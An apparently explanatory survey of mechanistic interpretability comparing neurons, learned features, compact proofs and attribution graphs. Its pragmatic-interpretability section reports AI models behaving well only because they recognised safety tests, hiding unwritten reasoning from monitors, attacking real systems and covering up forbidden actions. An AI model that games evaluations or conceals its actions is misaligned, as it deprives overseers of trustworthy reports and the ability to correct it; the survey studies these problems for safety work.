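Attention heads and layers are part of a network's design, so nobody has to search for them. The circuit for choosing an indirect object consisted of heads, most with a role that can be stated in one sentence. But a head's role can change with the task, as it did for the induction heads in that circuit, and naming a layer usually explains little because a layer is so large.

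An explanation that names only layers can leave out a lot of detail about the neurons inside them. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) estimated which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B most influenced the next word for each of ten million prompts, then looked for groups that repeatedly ranked near the top together. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes, after "an", words that start with a vowel.

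They tested the group by measuring KL divergence, which is 0 when an intervention leaves the next-word probabilities unchanged and grows as those probabilities change more. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons hardly changed most predictions. They then kept the six, along with four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and removed every other neuron in those layers. This left ten of 86,016 neurons, and the median divergence was 0.053. An explanation that named the six layers would be true, but it would include about 86,000 neurons that this behaviour hardly depends on.

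A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few directions, as two directions make a plane. Some quantities need a subspace because they don't fit on a single direction. The networks that learned modular addition, for example, placed numbers on a circle. Shilov and colleagues describe earlier work by Feucht and others, who trained a search to find the subspaces that Llama-3.1-8B uses for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Feucht's team then found 28 neurons in layer 18 whose outputs closely match those subspaces. An explanation of this case can name both the subspace, which shows what the layer represents, and the neurons that produce that representation.

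In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identify a broader, privileged set of representations that a model can report and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. They find it with the J-lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle of a model into the words it is poised to produce. This narrows where to look, but each representation in the set still needs its own explanation.

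The main difficulty with subspaces is that every layer has infinitely many, so researchers have to train a search to find the right one. As with the alignment maps in the previous section, the search may do some of the computation itself.

### The case for learned features

The main reason to prefer learned features is superposition. If features overlap, no short description of a single neuron will be accurate, but a sparse autoencoder might still recover the features.

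In 2023 the evidence seemed to favour this view. Cammarata recalls that when Bricken and colleagues had neurons in their small language model rated for interpretability, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Learned features were much easier to interpret. For example, one responded to Hebrew text and another to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters.

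Learned features can also describe the running list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token. This list has no neurons of its own, and it has far fewer entries than there are neurons writing to it, so there is more need for features to overlap in the list than in the neurons.

However, an autoencoder never reproduces activations exactly, and the errors matter. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that it is hard to convert worse predictions into an equivalent amount of computing power accurately, but he agreed with the basic point. An explanation in terms of the autoencoder's features would omit a good deal of what the model uses.

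It is also unclear which features to use. Leask and colleagues call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that the parts are indivisible. They compared autoencoders that had from 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

To check whether a smaller autoencoder's set of features was complete, researchers added features from a larger one. If adding a feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the feature duplicated information already there and had to replace a similar feature instead. At every increase in size they tested this way, from 768 to 12,288 features, some of the larger autoencoder's features carried new information, so the smaller sets were incomplete.

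To check whether an autoencoder's features were atomic, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had learned. It split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

The training penalty helps explain why such combinations arise. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and that an input has both at strength 1. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction at a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the penalty is lower. With three colours and three shapes, training can therefore favour nine features for combinations over six for the individual colours and shapes, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

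A combined feature isn't always a mistake. "Famous scientist from Germany" fits Max Planck as well as Einstein, so explaining an answer about Einstein may require the combined feature. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task, and they leave open whether canonical units exist. Their advice is sensible for anyone who wants a useful tool, but it doesn't help determine which parts the network itself uses. Finding readable features doesn't settle this either, because Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on random networks often produce features that score as well on readability as those from trained networks.

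### Interference weights

Even a perfect list of features would not give a clean wiring diagram. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. The pentagon network from the first section only has to reproduce its five features, so ideally it would have five connections, one from each feature to itself. But multiplying out the weights gives 25 connections, and the 20 extra ones are called interference weights. Each feature has a weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the two features further away.

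These weights affect what the network computes, but they don't help it and may make it worse. They aren't always small, since −0.81 is nearly as large in magnitude as 1. Olah and colleagues also see real and interference weights of similar sizes in the base64 feature.

Interference weights vary by chance, which helps distinguish them from real ones. When researchers trained two toy networks from different random starting points, the real weights were positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A more direct test is to remove a weight and see whether performance gets worse. This is practical for a toy network, but 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and the researchers worry that large models will ultimately need billions of features. They are testing shortcuts that need less computation, such as looking for weights with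 large average effects.

They present all this as preliminary, but they suspect that interference weights are the main obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to on one input. They also think AI alignment work can probably ignore these weights, though they aren't fully convinced. Ignoring them would be risky when explaining adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has altered to fool a network, because interference may be one of the causes.

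Naming neurons instead of learned features might not solve the problem. Neurons affect later neurons through the running list of numbers, and if features overlap there, some of the connections between neurons will also be interference.

### The case for neurons

Explaining a network in terms of its neurons requires no second network and no choice of dictionary size. The main objection to using neurons was that each has several unrelated functions. Three pieces of work from late 2026 argue that this is mostly wrong, but they count a neuron's functions differently.

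| Work | What counts as one job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | A main theme in what activates the neuron, with small related offshoots | Roughly 90% have one job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |
| Tigges and colleagues | A "mode": a group of similar circuits that drive the neuron and use its output | Most neurons have one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect |
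| Shone and Dunlap | A concept that the neuron adds to the running list on a given occasion | Two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

Cammarata begins with the circuit in the image network InceptionV1 that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In this circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination.

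Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that a shortage of neurons would force unrelated things to share one. This is good evidence that image networks can work without superposition, but it doesn't show that language models do.

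For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in newer models can have strong negative activations as well as positive ones, so the table counts each sign separately. He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

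The trouble with this explanation is that almost any two things are related if one looks hard enough. Even a cat's face and the front of a car both have two round shapes above a horizontal one. But recursive generalization is testable because it predicts that the neuron will acquire "diy" before "do it yourself" during training. Cammarata reports seeing this kind of growth wherever he has looked. He also concedes that the 90% depends on where one sets the cutoff. The weak activations of a neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, include other voyages and steam engines.

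Tigges and colleagues avoid some of this vagueness by looking at circuits. They ask which earlier parts of the model make a neuron fire and which later parts use its output, so two texts that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the model processes them in the same way. They found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

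They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions. A judge model could use them to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation of this kind could repair, though only for strong activations. Agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

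The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado, almost any description involving American states would separate those texts from random ones. Comparing them with passages about Utah would be a better test. The simulation result is stronger evidence because it requires the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token.

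Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron by what it adds to the running list. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed list of numbers, so it can only push the running list in one direction or its opposite. They use the J-lens to work out what that push means, and they test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which answers the worry that each layer has its own code. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

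The accuracy of their concept count depends on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages over many positions in text, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the result, and they propose an improved version. The 1% figure also does not account for a neuron that adds unrelated concepts in different contexts.

### What critics dispute

Several critics accept that neurons are more readable than people thought but doubt how much can be concluded from this. inneratom-ai questions the finding by Tigges and colleagues that a model loses little when it keeps only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations. The experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. One shared expert is always active, and the experiment removed none of its activations. Counting that expert,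 the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

Experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the model's own router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. But inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where a token's expert depends much less on what the token is.

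testingthewaters raises a different concern. Much of the point of interpretability was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including behaviour outside anything in the training data. A description that works well on ordinary text may not work on the inputs that matter most for this purpose.

A single readable neuron may also be too small a part to name. In the group for "an", removing any one of the six neurons barely changed the prediction, because the others could compensate. Yet neuron 11888 in layer 14 preserved much of the behaviour by itself, with a divergence of 0.68 when the other five were removed, compared with 4.56 when all six were. An explanation of this behaviour should therefore name the group and describe how its members compensate for one another. In another group, which copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from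 0.05 to 7.37, so an explanation of that behaviour has to name that neuron.

Such groups don't yet explain much of what the model does. Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. When they required a single group to account for at least 12 layers, the figure fell to 3.3%. Their method examines only the last token of each prompt and may miss many groups, so the true figures could be higher.

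In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two camps. She thinks something like superposition occurs in the running list, where space is short, but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She adds that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer working components than there are neurons. If she is right, the case for learned features is strong for the running list and weak for the neurons.

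### Which measurements would decide?

A fair comparison of neurons and learned features would use the same model and target behaviour, measure how many of each an explanation needs to reach a given accuracy, and count the autoencoder's reconstruction error against the features. For subject–verb agreement, researchers have found that circuits of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits of learned features. This removes one reason to prefer the features, though the evidence comes from only one, fairly simple, grammatical task.

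The comparison should also include random directions, each a random mixture of the neurons in a layer. If an AI can describe these as well as it describes neurons, we learn little from the descriptions about which parts are special. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes. Ideally, researchers would run neurons, learned features and random directions through the same tests, with near misses like Utah in place of random text.

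Researchers could test whether each neuron has one function by showing raters pairs of texts without telling them which pairs activate the same neuron. If raters also call many of the pairs that don't "related", a figure like 90% partly reflects how easily people find connections.

A part's practical usefulness is weaker evidence that an explanation should name it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This shows only that neurons are convenient to use, as the smallpox neuron was.

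For now, neurons seem the better starting point wherever a model has them, because using them requires fewer choices by the researcher. A learned feature is worth adding if it predicts the effect of some intervention when the neurons don't, or if it describes the running list, which has no neurons.

### What a label has to predict

An explanation has to label whichever parts it names, and a good label should let readers predict when a part is active, what activating it causes and how other parts use it. Shone and Dunlap give an example that shows why predicting when a part is active is not enough. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

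Suppose we label a neuron "promotes 'John' when that is the next word". If the label is right, the neuron should be active just before the first name of the Beatle who married Yoko Ono (John) and inactive just before the name of the author of the second Gospel (Mark). If it also fires before "Mark", the label is too narrow.

The next step is to change the activation. Only negative activations matter for this neuron. If $\mathbf{w}$ is its fixed list of numbers, an activation of −3 adds $-3\mathbf{w}$ to the running list. So if we set the neuron to a typical negative value on an unrelated question about someone's first name, "John" should become more likely. If we set it to zero on the question about the password tool, "John" should become less likely, though perhaps only slightly if other neurons also supply the name. The values should stay within the neuron's normal range, or we may learn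 little about ordinary runs.

Finally, we need to know how the neuron connects to the rest of the model. Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, so the neuron may raise the score of "John" directly or through later neurons. Path patching can separate these two effects and show whether the same earlier parts activate the neuron in both prompts. If the password tool and the Gospel activate it through different parts, Tigges and colleagues might count two modes where Shone and Dunlap count one concept. The label "John" would still describe what the neuron writes, but a complete label would have to include both input routes.

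## How complete and how short must an explanation be?

A complete copy of a network reproduces all of its behaviour but doesn't explain any of it. The statement "it predicts the next word" is easy to understand, but it is true of every language model, so it can't explain why one of them calls itself Qwen. A useful explanation has to fall between the two. Researchers disagree about where, partly because they want to use explanations for different things.

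### The Deep Blue standard

The strictest standard comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number in the program and every number it produced while running. The engineers would have known that each number meant one thing "and nothing else", and could have predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed it. Yudkowsky and Soares think interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they say they did not calculate this figure.

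They admire some of the field's results, including a demonstration by the research lab Transluce on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Transluce had collected the text that most strongly activated each part of the model and trained another AI to summarise it. When the model compared the two numbers, some of the strongest activations were associated with the 9/11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 as a date or a verse number. After the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but points out that the same bug would be trivial to fix in a five-line Python program, and that knowing roughly what millions of activations relate to is different from knowing everything about one of them.

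Even the Deep Blue standard doesn't guarantee a short explanation. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so an engineer who knew what every number meant still couldn't have read through the calculation behind a single move. She would have needed a summary, such as "the exchange wins a pawn". Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about cars. Someone who asks how a differential works wants to hear about gears, and an answer about quantum fields would be useless even if it were complete. Explaining a behaviour at the right level of detail therefore takes more than knowing what every part means.

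### Can terabytes become a paragraph?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think researchers want something impossible: a detailed description of a model that is also short enough for a person to work with, ideally short enough to hold in short-term memory. The weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could fit such a model's behaviour into a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably be orders of magnitude smaller. They also expect a compressed explanation to lose the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where many of the risks lie.

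This is convincing for a summary of a whole model. A kilobyte is a billionth of a terabyte. Some of the weights may be redundant, but a language model has learned the capital of Mongolia, the plot of *Hamlet* and the irregular verbs of French, and no paragraph implies all of that. An explanation of everything the model does has to be at least as long as a list of the unrelated things it has learned.

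An explanation of one behaviour has much less to cover than an explanation of the whole model. One sentence can describe the six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an", even though the model has 8 billion weights. The other weights are used for other tasks, so such a short explanation doesn't suggest that the model is needlessly large.

Edge cases matter even when an explanation covers a single behaviour. The circuit for choosing an indirect object reproduced few of GPT-2 small's mistakes until Zhang and colleagues added 63 components to it. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a similar problem in a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. Researchers found a group of parts that seemed to be involved in one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. A short explanation of a behaviour may therefore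 be accurate only on a narrow set of inputs, and researchers need to say which inputs those are.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also seem to assume that one person should be able to hold a whole explanation in mind at once. Programmers maintain software with millions of lines of code that none of them has read in full. They can do this because the code is divided into parts with limited connections, and they can mostly understand one part without the others. A full account of a network could likewise be a very long reference work with short entries. This would require networks to divide fairly cleanly into parts. That hope is more specific than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism and easier to test, though interference weights are one reason to doubt it.

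### Measuring the trade-off with compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the trade-off. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, no layers of neurons and about 8,300 weights. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs.

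The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.44. On the input 50, 49, 12, 3, the head therefore gives about 77% of its attention to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so 50 gets the highest score.

The aim is to use this interpretation to prove a statement of the form

$$\text{accuracy of the model} \geq b$$

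where $b$ is as high as possible. A proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation, applied to any model of this design, never gives a figure above the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of a computer carrying out that calculation on the weights of one particular model. The general argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

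The most obvious way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$ inputs (about 16.8 million) and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it attends to. For the input 20, 35, 50, 10, the proof uses simpler inputs that keep the largest number and the last number and include at most one of the others, such as 20, 20, 50, 10 and 35, 35, 50, 10. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

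Even shorter proofs use more of the interpretation. Since a number's size largely determines how much attention it gets, a proof can group all the numbers well below the largest one and assume the worst case for them, without checking each one.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the model works | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
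| Cubic | The model's separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that larger numbers get more attention, whatever the last number is | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to assume the worst about everything they leave unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, which uses the most damaging value instead of the average used in mean ablation. The models in the last row still get 99.92% of inputs right, so the gap of 30 percentage points between their accuracy and the guarantee reflects what the proof leaves out.

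Better understanding can raise the guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose a model's margin of victory is the sum of two contributions, A and B. In one situation A is 10 and B is 0, and in another A is 0 and B is about 10, so the sum is always about 10. But a short proof may have to find the lowest values of A and B separately, which only guarantees a sum of at least 0. If we know that B depends almost entirely on the situation, we can add its average in each situation to A before finding the lowest value, and the guarantee rises to nearly 10. The sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% with this trick, compared with 34.9% for a proof of about the same length without it.

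Gross and colleagues also compared models while keeping the type of proof fixed. The proofs tended to guarantee more for models whose attention more closely fit the rule that larger numbers get more attention. In the clearest case, differences in fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. This is evidence that the guarantee varies with faithfulness as well as length.

By this method, a complete copy of a network is a poor explanation because it is as long as possible, even though it is as accurate as possible. However, the method measures length by the number of steps a computer must take, which can differ from length for a human reader. "Attend most to the largest number and copy it" is short enough for anyone to read, but the proof based on it has two million steps.

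A bigger problem is that small errors add up. If a proof ignores 100 effects of size 0.01, they could total 1 if they all have the same sign. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for 1 unless someone can show why the effects cancel. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. A good explanation of a large model might therefore guarantee nothing, so they suggest that future work might settle for estimates of the typical case. They also acknowledge that the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about these models.

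### Accuracy and brevity are not the only virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability has made limited progress because it lacks a general way to evaluate explanations. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework draws on four perspectives in the philosophy of science:

- The Bayesian perspective asks how probable an explanation makes the evidence, and how plausible it was beforehand.
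- The Kuhnian perspective comes from Thomas Kuhn, who wanted theories to be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful.
- The Deutschian perspective comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks a good explanation is hard to vary, so that changing a detail ruins it.
- The nomological perspective looks for general laws, as Hempel did.

The account of the tiny transformers does well by some of these standards. It is simple, it fits nearly every input, and it is hard to vary, since replacing "largest" with "last" makes it wrong on about three-quarters of inputs. But it covers only one small task, and it doesn't follow from any known law about neural networks.

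Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they take many of these virtues into account. The proofs directly reward accuracy and simplicity, precise explanations give tighter guarantees, and a proof generally needs a causal-mechanistic explanation to guarantee anything worthwhile. However, a guarantee about one model does not reward an explanation for also making sense of other behaviours or other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend working on this by looking for explanations that unify separate findings and for principles that hold across networks.

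Simplicity needs a clear definition because the length of an explanation depends on what we count. An explanation that names one layer is shorter than one that names ten neurons if we count the parts, but far longer if we count the weights inside them. Studies of circuits often count heads or connections, studies of sparse autoencoders count active features, and work on compact proofs counts operations. Until researchers agree on what to count, one explanation will often be simpler than another only when measured in the chosen unit. Even with an agreed unit, a list of explanatory virtues doesn't determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for a shorter explanation.

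### How much do attribution graphs explain?

Explaining a modern language model involves far more parts than explaining a transformer with one head. In 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method called attribution graphs, which traces how a model gets from a prompt to its next word. As Jermyn explains in the announcement, the aim was to uncover the strategies that models learn for themselves in training. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, roughly as follows:

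1. Build a *replacement model*, in which learned features take over the work of the original neurons. There were 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. Run one prompt, and copy the attention patterns from the original model.
3. At each layer and token, add an *error term* equal to whatever the features got wrong.
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, and draw the result as a graph.
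5. Remove the weakest parts of the graph, group similar features together, and test the story by intervening on the original model.

For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The model evidently identified the state as an intermediate step, though the graph also contained a more direct path from the Dallas features to "Austin".

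Before the pruning in step 5, this version of the model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because the error terms make up any difference. If the original neurons add 5 to some number and the features add only 4.2, the error term supplies the other 0.8. Nobody can interpret the 0.8, and in some graphs much of the influence on the output passes through terms like this. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended where it did, because the attention patterns are copied from the original. In the companion methods paper's test on a smaller model, replacing the neurons with features without this help preserved the most likely next word only about half the time.

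Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is impressive for a production model, but it doesn't mean they had explained a quarter of the model. They chose the prompts and judged what was satisfying, and even a successful graph shows only part of the computation. The published case studies were also successes, so a reader who generalised from them would overestimate how often the method works.

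### The case for settling for less

By the time those papers appeared, several leading researchers were losing confidence in full explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had given up the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering networks and would work directly on problems that matter for safety. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Wiblin on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

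Nanda and colleagues' argument draws on their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, which is another version of the trade-off between completeness and brevity. The scores improved, but the team realised that they didn't know how useful the improvement was. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable but was unrealistic, and nobody could say how small the error had to be before the features became useful.

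They learned more by trying to use the features. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. They now recommend choosing a *proxy task*, an objective test where success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. One example is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They also advise starting with the simplest methods, such as reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

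Their best example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda stressed that this simple intervention had worked better than more complex methods. The team learned that the original result was misleading without having to explain how the model recognised tests or what the rest of it was doing.

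Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may be losing the ability to read a model's reasoning, which is their easiest way to check on it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needs to find out what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Both problems need to be addressed before there is a complete theory of neural networks.

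Some new tools produce very short explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description that loses information makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training favours informative ones. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which it believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and confirmed the findings with other methods.

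Such results count against Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". But the results are compatible with their view that researchers should start from higher-level patterns instead of neurons and circuits, since a direction for test awareness is one of those patterns, and it helped without anyone having to explain the mechanism behind it.

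### The case for continuing

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind don't think more ambitious work should stop, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment. Cammarata's findings about readable neurons have since made some researchers more hopeful.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the two aims can't easily coexist. Interpretability research is expensive, and if people judge it by its scores on practical tasks, it has to compete with methods that don't use the model's internals. High-scoring work then survives, whether or not it produced the most understanding. The post's example is natural language autoencoders, where one can't trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the describing model may invent thoughts that the original never had. The worry is reasonable, since Fraser-Taliente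 and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. But they check the results with independent methods, which is the right response, and an unreliable description can still help investigators decide where to look.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that major discoveries rarely start with a plan for using them. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical steps. History has many examples of both, which suggests that the whole field shouldn't make the same choice, but doesn't settle how a particular team should spend the next two years. Yudkowsky and Soares would like a foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, even though they think it is far behind where it needs to be and don't think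 understanding an AI would be enough to make it safe.

The strongest reason to want a complete explanation is that it could reveal problems nobody has thought of. As testingthewaters recalls, Elhage and colleagues had this in mind when they proposed reverse-engineering, and even hoped to anticipate problems in models that nobody had built yet. A proxy task can measure progress only on a problem that someone has already identified. Anthropic's researchers looked for test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 after a result seemed too good to be true, and a less obvious problem might not have prompted a search.

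How complete an explanation must be depends on whether someone wants to show that a model contains something or that it doesn't. A single direction was enough to show that test awareness was improving Sonnet 4.5's results. Showing that nothing else was improving them would require an account of everything that affects the model's behaviour in tests, or at least a limit on how much the unexplained parts could matter. Compact proofs provide such a limit by using the worst case for whatever they leave out, but Gross and colleagues studied models with only about 8,300 weights.

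## How do mechanistic accounts differ from statistical and population-level ones?

Some accounts of neural networks are short because they leave out individual parts. The gas laws relate pressure to temperature without tracking any molecule, and researchers have found comparable laws for networks. Whether such a law competes with a circuit explanation depends on which group it describes and what question it is used to answer.

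### Neurons, inputs and networks

The group may be many neurons in one network, many inputs to one network, or many trained networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of all three.

One example is a network of 200 neurons that learns to imitate a fixed network of three. If its output is scaled down, its weights change a lot in training, and its neurons gather into groups that match the three they imitate. If its output is scaled up, the network still improves, but its weights barely move because the scaling magnifies the effect of tiny weight changes. The scaling explains whether the neurons as a group will develop new features, but not what any particular neuron will do.

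Image classifiers provide an example with inputs. Late in training, the final-layer activations for all pictures of one class gather tightly around a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle. Theorists have explained this as the arrangement that minimises a common measure of error plus a small penalty on large weights. This explains why the classes are evenly spaced, but not how the network recognises a cat.

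Trained diffusion models turn random noise into pictures, and models with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise. This seems to be partly because they all tend to work on small regions of an image and adapt to the shapes in it. The wiring of any one network would not explain why differently built networks agree.

These accounts all describe more than correlations. Changing the scale of the output changes how the neurons behave, so the scale is a cause in Woodward's sense. A population-level account can be causal without naming the parts at work on one input. Researchers run into problems when they use a statistic about a group to decide how important a part is.

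### Why a share of the variance is not a cause

Suppose an output is on when exactly one of two independent parts, A and B, is on. A is on half the time.

| A | B | Output | How often, if B is on 50% of the time | How often, if B is on 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 25% | 45% |
| on | off | on | 25% | 45% |
| off | on | on | 25% | 5% |
| on | on | off | 25% | 5% |

If B is on half the time, the output is on half the time whether A is on or off. Knowing the state of A doesn't help predict the output, so A accounts for 0% of the output's variance.

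If B is on 10% of the time, the output is on 90% of the time when A is on and 10% of the time when A is off. The output is still on half the time overall, so its variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The two averages, 0.9 and 0.1, each differ from 0.5 by 0.4, so A accounts for $0.4^2 = 0.16$ of that variance, or 64% of the total.

The mechanism is the same in both cases, and only the inputs have changed. B accounts for 0% of the variance both times, even though switching B always switches the output. The variance that A doesn't account for comes from the combination of A and B.

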